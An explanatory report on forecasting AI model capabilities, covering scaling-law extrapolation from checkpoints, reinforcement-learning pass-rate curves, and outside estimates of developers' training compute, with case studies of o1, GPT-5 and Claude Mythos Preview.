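A developer can measure the drop in loss directly by branching. It copies a checkpoint, trains the copy briefly while lowering the learning rate almost to zero, and tests the result. The main run continues from the original checkpoint at the high rate. If each branch uses a tenth as many tokens as the main run has used so far, a branch at 4 trillion tokens takes another 0.4 trillion and produces a finished model trained on 4.4 trillion. Several branches give the losses of finished models that are the same size but trained on different amounts of data. Because size is fixed, the Chinchilla formula reduces to a constant plus a term that shrinks as training data increases. The developer can fit this formula to the losses and extrapolate to the end of the run.

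Developers often change the data as well as the learning rate near the end of training. *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pattern as a long first stage on a broad mixture, then shorter stages with more high-quality data. A branch that lowers the learning rate but keeps the first-stage mixture will still understate the finished model's capabilities.

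Another approach is to include the learning-rate schedule in the scaling law. *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (2024) proposes this formula for the loss at step s:

L(s) = L₀ + A × S₁^(−α) − C × S₂

L₀, A, α and C are fitted constants, and C does not stand for compute here. S₁ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far, so the second term describes steady progress. S₂ measures how far the rate has come down and for how long, so the last term describes the extra drop from annealing. The fitted formula accurately predicted whole loss curves under schedules that the researchers had not used in the fit. But S₂ is zero while the rate is constant, so a run that has not begun annealing contains no information about C. The developer has to estimate C from a branch or a smaller finished run.

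The effect on benchmark scores can be much larger than you would expect from the effect on loss. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on 20 billion and 40 billion tokens, each with a complete learning-rate schedule, and compared them with checkpoints saved at the same token counts during a 160-billion-token run. They fine-tuned all four models on the same 100,000 examples before testing them on mathematics.

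| Model | Multiple-choice tests | Easiest MATH problems, one attempt | Easiest MATH problems, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens, full run | 46.4% | 2.8% | 17.9% |
| 20 billion tokens, checkpoint | 46.1% | 2.5% | 11.4% |
| 40 billion tokens, full run | 49.4% | 3.0% | 18.0% |
| 40 billion tokens, checkpoint | 49.1% | 1.4% | 9.4% |

On the multiple-choice tests, the checkpoints scored less than half a point below the fully trained models. On the mathematics problems, the 40-billion-token checkpoint solved only about half as many as the fully trained model when both had 16 attempts. The one-attempt scores were 3.0% and 1.4% of the 437 problems, or 13 and six correct answers, which are too few to mean much. The checkpoints' 16-attempt score also fell between 20 and 40 billion tokens, while the fully trained models' score stayed level. Qi and colleagues attribute the gap to the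 unfinished schedule and advise against using checkpoints as substitutes for fully trained models.

### Noise between checkpoints

Benchmark scores also rise and fall temporarily from one checkpoint to the next. In *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025) trained seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters on Japanese, English and computer code. They saved checkpoints every several hundred to a thousand steps and tested them on nine kinds of task. The 13-billion-parameter model generally improved over the run, but its scores fluctuated throughout on every kind of task except translation. Answers to many questions kept switching between right and wrong until late in training. Larger models were not reliably steadier than smaller ones.

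Over the last fifth of the largest model's checkpoints, its score on multiple-choice questions had a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points. If the errors at different checkpoints are independent, the difference between two checkpoints' scores has a standard deviation of about 4 points, so a forecaster who compares only two checkpoints could easily mistake noise for progress. The overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points because errors on different kinds of task partly cancelled out.

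One remedy is to average the parameters of several neighbouring checkpoints and test the resulting model. In one of Nishida and colleagues' settings, this reduced the standard deviation of the overall score from 0.6 to 0.4 points and raised the score from 47.7% to 48.3%. They argue mathematically that the averaged model should do about as well as its parts do on average, which explains the steadier score but not the higher one. Averaging may have part of the effect of annealing, since both bring the parameters closer to the centre of the region they are moving around in. For tests with a few fixed options, they also chose each answer by a vote among the checkpoints, which had a similar effect but required running every checkpoint.

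Researchers can also average scores across checkpoints. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested their models every 1,000 steps and averaged the results over the second half of training. When comparing two training methods, they called a gain stable only if it was larger than its standard deviation across those checkpoints. This is a sensible rule for choosing between methods, but an average that includes older checkpoints will understate the current performance of a model that is still improving.

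The choice of test questions adds noise too. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) uses results from 102 existing models to estimate how hard each question is and how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. It applies the same formula that Epoch AI uses for whole benchmarks in the ECI. The software gives a checkpoint one question, updates its estimate of the checkpoint's ability, and then picks the question that would most reduce the uncertainty in that estimate. The chosen questions are easy early in training and difficult by the end.

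They tested this on 61 to 94 checkpoints from each of six models. To measure noise, they divided the sum of all the rises and falls in a score during a run by its net change, so a steady rise gives about 1. With 100 questions per benchmark, their method gave 6.1, compared with 30.5 for an earlier method of choosing small test sets. For a score that rises by 20 points over a run, that means a total movement of 122 points instead of 610. The rank correlation between checkpoint order and score also rose from 0.69 to 0.85.

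Adaptive testing depends on knowing how hard the questions are. If every earlier model failed a question, their results show that it is hard but not how hard. The method will therefore be least precise for a frontier run once its abilities exceed those of the models used to calibrate the questions.

### Estimating scores from a model's internal states

Testing a checkpoint is slow when the model has to write out full answers. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained a small network, called a probe, to estimate, before a model writes anything, whether it will answer a question correctly.

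They had a checkpoint answer each training question eight times and recorded the share of correct answers. They then trained the probe to predict that share from the model's internal states, the numbers each layer produces as the model reads the question. To test a later checkpoint, they only had to run it once over each new question and give its internal states to the probe. For OLMo 3 7B, an openly available model, this cut the time per checkpoint from 47 minutes to three. For a version of the model that reasons at length, it was more than 200 times faster.

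Liu and colleagues measured the chance that the probe would give a higher estimate to a question the model usually answers correctly than to one it usually gets wrong. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe 1. Over six benchmarks, the best probe averaged 0.79, compared with 0.58 for estimates based on the model's loss. Its results ranged from 0.67 on MMLU to 0.92 on HumanEval, though the HumanEval figure comes from only 64 test questions.

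Probes also worked on checkpoints later than the ones they were trained on. A probe trained at step 200,000 had a value of 0.76 at that step and 0.75 at the end of pretraining, more than a million steps later. On Apertus, another open model, the value for a probe trained at step 400,000 fell from 0.78 to 0.74 by step 2,627,000.

These figures are of limited use for forecasting because the probe needs the internal states of the checkpoint it is evaluating. At step 200,000, it can't predict how the model will do at step 1,400,000. It can also rank questions well and still get the overall score wrong. When Liu and colleagues damaged a checkpoint by adding random noise to its parameters, its average score fell from 49.8% to 29.2%, but the probe's estimate fell only from 51.6% to 45.6%, while the ranking measure stayed at 0.76. The estimate would have warned a developer of a problem but greatly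 understated its severity.

### Predicting the end of a reinforcement learning run

In RL, forecasters follow the pass rate, the share of attempts at the training problems that succeed, because loss doesn't track progress at this stage. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, and it often levels off well below that. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to it:

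R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after an amount C of RL compute, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the run approaches with unlimited compute. M is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts at 30% and has a ceiling of 65%, M is 5,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), and B is 1.5.

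| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Pass rate | Gain from the last fourfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 33.9% | |
| 5,000 | 47.5% | 13.6 points |
| 20,000 | 61.1% | 13.6 points |
| 80,000 | 64.5% | 3.4 points |

A forecaster who had seen only the first three rows could reasonably expect another 13.6 points and predict 74.7%.

Khatri and colleagues collected points for the curve by testing the model every 100 steps on 1,000 mathematics problems they had set aside, with 16 attempts at each. They left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the score rises quickly and does not follow the curve. They then tried many combinations of ceiling and midpoint, fitted the steepness for each, and kept the combination with the smallest error.

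In the study's largest test, researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours and fitted the curve to the first half of the run. The second half followed the curve closely. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, they fitted the first 16,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted the course of the run up to 45,000. The whole study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours.

The forecast depended heavily on the shape of the curve. A power law, the usual form for pretraining loss, predicted an eventual pass rate of 100% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Leaving out more of the early data changed that to 74%. The S-shaped curve predicted 64.5% in both cases, and the run levelled off near 65%.

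These forecasts extrapolated much less far than those for pretraining. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from models with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute, while Khatri and colleagues extended their curves by a factor of two or three. Predicting the second half of a run is also fairly easy if the score is already close to its ceiling. In the worked example, going from 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours adds less than one point. The forecast for the larger model is a harder test because it began about a third of the way through the run.

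The curve also applies only to stable training methods. The team's initial method broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than a tenth of the model's answers became so long that the software cut them off. Forecasts made before such a failure do not predict it. Even for stable methods, small technical choices can change the ceiling. With one method, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. This difference was far larger than chance variation, since three repeats of the team's best method had ceilings within 1.5 points of their middle value.

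Allowing answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 made training slower at first but better in the end, as did using larger batches of problems at each step. A developer that compares two unfinished runs by their current scores can therefore choose the wrong one. Fitting a curve to each run is safer, provided both have gone far enough to show their trend.

Khatri and colleagues mainly forecast scores on new problems drawn from the same collection as the training problems. These scores usually rose together with scores on outside benchmarks, but in runs with small batches, the outside scores stopped improving while scores on the new problems continued to rise. The formula also assumes that the model and its training data stay the same. If a developer adds new kinds of task halfway through, the earlier scores follow a different curve from the later ones.

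### Tests of the RL curve in 2026

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts on benchmarks outside the training collection. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems in one run and added 5,000 coding problems in another. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps, then continued both runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

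The paper compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler rule under which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Meta had reported steady gains of this kind in training scores for its Muse Spark model. The two rules fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well, so a forecaster at that point would have had little basis for choosing between them. After that, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the simpler rule, while the mixed run levelled off and fitted the S-shaped curve better.

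Both rules gave reliable forecasts for mathematics and for the average over all benchmarks, but worse ones for coding and planning. The average was again easier to predict than its parts. Cheng and colleagues also explain mathematically why both rules work. In a simplified model, RL mostly changes how often a language model chooses each reasoning strategy, and either rule approximates that process over a limited range. The argument therefore supports short extrapolations more than long ones.

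Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, explain that the ceiling is hard to estimate because the curve flattens only after very long training. A run that stops earlier doesn't contain the information needed to locate the ceiling. Most of their own runs covered only the rising part of the curve, so they used the straight-line rule instead.

Researchers have studied whether pretraining results can forecast the results of reinforcement learning (RL). Running many combinations of pretraining and RL on large language models would cost too much, so they used chess. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning about moves, and then trained them with RL on chess puzzles. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, the pretraining loss predicted how well a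 model would do after a given amount of RL. Models pretrained on more data also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

If this holds for frontier models, a developer could roughly forecast the results of the RL stage before starting it. Chess is a favourable case, though, because the pretraining data, the RL tasks and the test all concern the same narrow skill. Cheng and colleagues found much less regularity across subjects. The same mathematics training moved the scores of Qwen models and Google's Gemma models in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics.

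A forecast of the one-attempt pass rate can also mislead about what a model can do with many attempts. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, RL usually raised the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, but with 1,024 attempts the trained model often solved fewer problems than the original, especially in mathematics. On BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, the pass rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. Someone concerned about a user who can try a thousand times needs a separate forecast for that case.

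Evidence from other kinds of learning is mixed. *EdgeBench* (2026) fitted the same type of S-shaped curve to the progress of five models as they learned from a set of environments over 12 hours. Curves fitted to the early part accurately predicted the rest when the researchers averaged over all 134 tasks, but the fit became worse as they averaged over fewer. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that an RL agent's training data changes as the agent improves, unlike a fixed collection of text. After testing predictions, it argues that scaling laws do not exist for arbitrary environments. A developer can't assume that a curve that worked for mathematics problems will work for a new kind of task, such as running a long software project.

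### From the pretrained model to the product

A correct forecast of the pretrained model can still be far off for the product users receive. In the EvoLM study, a model with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on 160 billion tokens and then fine-tuned, solved 6% of the problems in a cleaned-up version of GSM8K. When the researchers trained the same pretrained model on another 50 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web pages, before fine-tuning, it solved 21%. More of this specialised training gradually lowered scores on general multiple-choice tests, so a forecaster watching only those tests would have seen a slight decline and missed the large improvement in mathematics.

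More pretraining doesn't always improve the finished model. Qi and colleagues gave fine-tuned models 16 attempts at each maths problem and took the most common answer. Accuracy rose from 8% to 15% when pretraining increased from 20 billion to 80 billion tokens, but only to 17% at 320 billion. On some tasks outside maths, accuracy fell after 160 billion tokens. They also found that loss was a poor guide to accuracy after post-training. Scores from a separate model trained to judge answers correlated better with accuracy on most tasks, at about 0.62 to 0.84.

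In 2023, Davidson and others proposed a common unit for such gains, the compute-equivalent gain. It is how many times more training compute a developer would need to get the same improvement without the new technique. Suppose a benchmark score rises by 5 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, and giving the model a search tool adds 3.5 points. The tool is then equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^0.7, or about five. Davidson and others estimated that most of the techniques they examined, such as tools, better prompts, fine-tuning, and generating several answers and picking the best, were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase, usually at a small fraction of the original training cost.

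The unit makes different techniques comparable, but the result depends heavily on the benchmark. If the score rose by only 2 points for every tenfold increase in compute, the same 3.5-point gain would equal about a 56-fold increase in compute. Gains from separate techniques don't simply multiply, because a better model may already do what the tool or prompt was adding, as happened with coding scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified. A forecaster can use these estimates to widen the range of possible outcomes, but can't add a fixed bonus to every new model.

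### The case of o1

OpenAI released the first version of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, after training it with large-scale RL. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. A forecast based on pretraining loss could not have accounted for this training method.

A better estimate of training compute would hardly have helped, since even an almost exact figure would have shown an outsider nothing unusual about o1. OpenAI did not publish how it trained the model, and Khatri and colleagues credit the Chinese developer DeepSeek with the first comprehensive public account of training such a model. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, adding 3.75% to pretraining compute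 would lower the loss by less than 0.001.

Longer reasoning also makes a model's score depend on how many tokens it may write before answering. More tokens cost more and take longer. A forecast for such a model should specify the token limit and which tools the model has.

OpenAI was better placed than outsiders to forecast because it could watch its own RL runs. Once o1 made the method known, outsiders could at least begin to treat RL compute as a separate input.

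RL compute grew very quickly at first. Khatri and colleagues report that it increased more than tenfold from o1 to its successor o3, and by a similar amount from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. Such growth is easy while RL is a small part of total compute. If RL starts at 3.75% of pretraining compute, one tenfold increase brings it to 37.5%, and a second to nearly four times pretraining compute. After that, RL compute can grow only about as fast as the developer's supply of chips, unless the developer moves compute from other work.

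The right balance between the two stages may also change with the budget. For the smallest chess model in Shen and colleagues' comparison, the best share of compute for RL rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. If the gains of 2024 and 2025 came mainly from developers catching up to the right balance, extending those gains in a straight line would overestimate later progress. Developers seldom publish how they divide their compute, so outsiders can't easily tell which have already reached it.

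## Estimating a developer's compute from outside

Scaling laws and many regressions need a figure for compute, which the developers of frontier models now rarely publish. But data centres are visible from the air, need permits and draw a lot of electricity, and chip makers and cloud companies report their sales to investors. Analysts use this evidence to estimate how many chips a developer has, then make assumptions about how it uses them.

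### The arithmetic of a training run

The basic formula is

compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could perform each second if it never had to wait for data. Utilisation is the share of that speed it achieves in practice. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many developers used for training in 2024, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP a second when it stores each number in 16 bits. If a developer runs 200,000 of them at 40% utilisation for 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds, the run uses

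200,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 6 × 10^26 FLOP

The example is realistic. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1, a data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) built in Memphis, had the computing power of 200,000 H100s in February 2025.

The table changes one input at a time. The ranges for speed and utilisation come from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), and the other two are illustrative.

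| Input | Low value | Result (FLOP) | High value | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 3 × 10^26 | 300,000 | 9 × 10^26 |
| Peak speed | 10^15 (16-bit) | 6 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^15 (8-bit) | 1.2 × 10^27 |
| Utilisation | 20% | 3 × 10^26 | 60% | 9 × 10^26 |
| Time | 60 days | 4 × 10^26 | 150 days | 1.0 × 10^27 |

The run uses 1 × 10^26 FLOP if every input is at its low value and 4.7 × 10^27 if every input is at its high value. Errors in the four inputs rarely all push the estimate in the same direction, so if they are independent, a fairer range is about 2.6 × 10^26 to 1.8 × 10^27, still a factor of seven. Epoch AI estimates that the compute of the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, so a sevenfold range covers more than fourteen months of growth.

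Utilisation is especially hard to guess for reinforcement learning (RL), because the chips spend much of their time generating attempts at tasks, which uses them less efficiently. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% utilisation for pretraining on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. For RL, it gives 5% to 20% in one place and 1% to 10% in another. At 10% utilisation, the 200,000 chips in the example would perform only 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

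A developer's spending provides a rough check on the compute estimate. The example run takes 432 million chip-hours, which would cost $650 million to $1.3 billion at the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume. A developer that spent much less than this on research in a year probably didn't carry out such a run.

### Counting the chips

Power is often the easiest input for an outsider to find. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a figure of about 1,450 watts per H100, including the chip's share of the server and other computing equipment. The 200,000 chips in the example would therefore need about 290 megawatts.

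Estimating the number of chips from a site's power requires more guesswork. Suppose a permit allows a site 300 megawatts. If all of that powers H100s and their servers, the site holds about 206,000 H100s. If it also has to cover cooling and other building needs, and the site draws 1.3 watts for every watt of computing equipment, the site holds about 159,000. The developer may instead have installed Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, which each draw about 2,090 watts and have 2.53 times the H100's peak speed at 8-bit precision. If all 300 megawatts went to computing equipment, the site would then have the computing power of about 363,000 H100s, which analysts would write as 363,000 H100-equivalents.

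OpenAI is the easiest case because it has disclosed its total power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumed that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia had sold about three months earlier, and estimated that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending and the rental price of chips gave 1.64 million. The two methods use different evidence, so their agreement is encouraging, but their estimates for the end of 2024 were further apart, at 384,000 and 506,000.

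The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. The main source for its capacity at the end of 2025, 1.4 gigawatts, is a memo that its competitor OpenAI wrote for investors. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's. This may be because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, or because it paid less for its chips, many of which are Amazon's Trainium2 rather than Nvidia's.

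Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

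The interval for SpaceXAI is narrow because most of its chips were in two large data centres of its own. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies also use chips to choose which advertisements and posts to show, and Google rents many of its chips to customers.

Epoch AI also compiles records of individual data centres from satellite images and permits. According to its *AI data centers*, these records covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute by September 2026. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The records help a forecaster judge how large a run a single site could support, but they don't always show who is using the site. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1 from its competitor xAI, a change that satellite images of the building would not have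 shown.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates from records of chip sales and ownership that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. Google owned about a quarter of the world total and Meta about a tenth. OpenAI and Anthropic owned almost none of the chips they used. The five developers in the table together probably used less than half of the world's supply.

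Smuggling hides the real users of some chips, which makes outside estimates of Chinese developers' compute less reliable, except where the developers publish details of their own runs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a central estimate of 660,000, about a third of China's total compute.

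### The largest known runs

As of mid-2026, the largest training run with a public compute estimate was Grok 4's. xAI released the model in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that its training used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly less than the run in the worked example.

If a developer has published a model's parameter count (N) and the number of tokens it was trained on (D), analysts can estimate its training compute as 6ND FLOP without counting chips. Where the developer has published neither, Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from the model's benchmark scores, as it did for some of the 33 public models that it believes took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Such an estimate is good enough for listing large models, but it can't be used to test whether compute predicts benchmark scores, because it was derived from them.

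In May 2025 Epoch AI projected how many models would pass certain compute thresholds. This matters to regulators because some laws apply to models above a fixed amount of compute. Epoch AI projected the compute of each year's largest training run from spending on chips, chip performance per dollar and the length of runs. It then assumed that the compute of other models would be distributed below that maximum roughly as it had been since 2010, and sampled from this distribution to estimate how many models would pass each threshold.

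| By the start of | Models above 10^26 FLOP (central projection) |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 |
| 2027 | about 30 |
| 2028 | 80 |
| 2030 | over 200 |

The alternative scenarios for 2027 ranged from about 10 to 80 models. Epoch AI tested a simpler version of the method by fitting it to data up to 2022 and predicting the number of new models in 2024. Across four thresholds, the predictions were off by an average of five models.

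The 2027 projection is difficult to check against the count so far. Grok 3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10^26 FLOP, in February 2025, and few developers have since published enough to show whether their models have passed it. The projection covers publicly known models with a compute estimate, so growing secrecy could keep the count low even if developers train as many large models as expected. McCandlish's remark that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP suggests that the number actually trained may be low too.

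### How a developer divides its chips

Even an exact count of a developer's chips doesn't show how much compute will go into its next model, because the developer also uses them to serve customers, generate training data, run experiments and train models that it never releases. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve users in 2025 and about half for research and development, which had a larger share the year before.

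Final training runs take up only a small part of the research half. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. To find out whether this was typical, Denain and Wu looked at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had just disclosed their research compute spending to sell shares in Hong Kong. They estimated the training compute of the models that each company released about a quarter later, and converted it into dollars using a range of utilisation rates and rental prices.

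| Developer | Spending on research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The shares are uncertain, partly because about 40% of MiniMax's total for final runs comes from one video model, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. The figures also measure spending, not operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, when jobs fail or researchers look for bugs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

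A developer can make its final training run several times larger without buying any chips, by moving chips from experiments to the run for a few months. It can also double its number of chips and keep the run the same size. Over a year or so, an outsider's estimate of how many chips a developer has therefore gives little more than an upper limit on the size of its next run.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

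OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Each earlier GPT generation had used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5, though stronger on many useful tasks such as coding and search, very probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

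The explanation is post-training. Until late 2024, developers typically spent about a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Then they found ways to get gains from larger amounts of RL, as with o1. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a developer get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a model that once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could now be matched with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. Epoch AI cautions that the factor of ten is approximate and depends on the benchmark.

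OpenAI could have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5, perhaps with even better results, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time. RL on a larger model takes longer and needs more experiments, and OpenAI didn't yet have enough suitable training tasks. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. This account fits the evidence, but it is Epoch AI's inference, since OpenAI has not published the compute of either model.

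GPT-4.5 did about as well as its compute implied. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow fitted benchmark scores to pretraining compute for eight of Meta's Llama 3 models and extended the trend from GPT-4 to a model with ten times its compute. GPT-4.5 was on the trend or slightly above it. A forecaster with good compute figures could have used this method to predict GPT-4.5's performance fairly well. But the same method would have wrongly predicted that GPT-5 would be weaker than GPT-4.5.

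GPT-5 was an extreme case of a wider pattern. According to Epoch AI, most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The largest training runs were growing fivefold a year, or more than fiftyfold over that period. The models with the most compute were often not the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly outperform its competitors.

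Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so the whole effort behind GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute than the effort behind GPT-4.5. An outsider who had followed this spending would have expected progress to continue, but could not have known that it would come from a smaller final training run than GPT-4.5's.

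Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5, because the rapid growth in post-training could not last. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, but we can't tell from its scores whether the prediction was right, since GPT-5 had already shown that a better model may have used less compute.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but published no compute figure for it. The model was well above the trend of Anthropic's earlier models, and outsiders wanted to know whether a much larger training run explained this. One analyst, reasoning from Anthropic's overall chip supply, speculated that training it had taken around 10^27 FLOP. Another estimated about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the later Mythos 5.

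A guess at a run's compute based on the size of the developer's fleet can't be precise, because the fleet's size and the share used for the run are both uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 is 0.84 to 1.72 million H100-equivalents. At the speed and utilisation in the worked example, a 90-day run would take 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP if it used a tenth of the smaller fleet, and about ten times as much, 2.7 × 10^27, if it used half of the larger one.

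Anthropic's spending suggests the lower part of that range. Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025. If 10% to 23% of this went to final runs, as at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, those runs cost about $400 million to $900 million. At $2 per chip-hour, that buys roughly 3 × 10^26 to 7 × 10^26 FLOP for all the models together. This estimate could easily be too low for Mythos Preview, since Anthropic's spending was growing quickly and some of the training may have taken place in 2026.

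Anthropic also charged five times as much per token for Mythos Preview as for Claude Opus 4.7, which suggests that Mythos Preview is the larger model. But a company short of chips may charge more simply because demand is high.

Training compute of 10^27 FLOP, even if that estimate was accurate, would not have explained the jump, because the long-run trend in the largest training runs implied about that much compute for early 2026. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research and kept the details secret. METR, which later saw internal records, concluded that faster compute growth had not caused Anthropic's acceleration.

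### Turning compute into a capability forecast

The best-known forecast of a developer's compute several years ahead is part of AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimated that chips would improve 1.35 times a year and that makers would produce 1.65 times as much chip area each year. The second figure depends on two bottlenecks, high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that connects it to the processor. Multiplying the two rates gives growth of about 2.25 times a year, enough to take the world's stock of AI compute from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. Dean also expected the leading developer's share to rise, so its own compute would grow 3.4 times a year.

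The early part of this forecast has held up well. Dean expected a world total of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which is between Epoch AI's estimates of 16 million running and 20 million sold. For OpenAI, Dean started from 460,000 at the end of 2024. Growth of 3.4 times gives about 1.6 million a year later, compared with Epoch AI's 1.74 million.

Inferring ability from compute is much less reliable than estimating the compute itself. Dean calculates that in late 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. Dean derives the number of copies from the compute forecast and assumptions about the model's size and efficiency, but takes their superintelligence from the rest of the AI 2027 scenario. Dean describes the forecasts of chip production and ownership as informed, and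 says the later parts depend far more on the progress that the scenario assumes.

A more modest approach is to estimate how a trend in ability would change if compute grew more slowly. Suppose each doubling of compute multiplies the time horizon by the same amount. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. If that growth produced a doubling of the horizon every 4.2 months, growth of 2.5 times a year would lengthen the doubling time to about 6.4 months. Over eighteen months, a horizon of 12 hours would then grow to about 85 hours instead of 230.

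Growth of 2.5 times a year is a natural figure to try because, according to Epoch AI, the AI computing power that chip makers add each quarter has grown at that rate since 2024. A developer can exceed that rate only by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI gives the example of two developers that together start with 20% of the total and grow a third faster than the world as a whole. They reach 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. The world's supply of chips therefore need not slow the leaders within eighteen months, though it probably will later unless production speeds up. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on compute was still rising fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold.

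The horizon calculation depends on the assumption that growth in compute drives growth in time horizons. Both rose steadily for years, which would happen if the assumption were true, but also if growing investment in AI drove both. Training methods also improved over the same years, and the calculation counts their effect as an effect of compute.

### Better methods and the compute to find them

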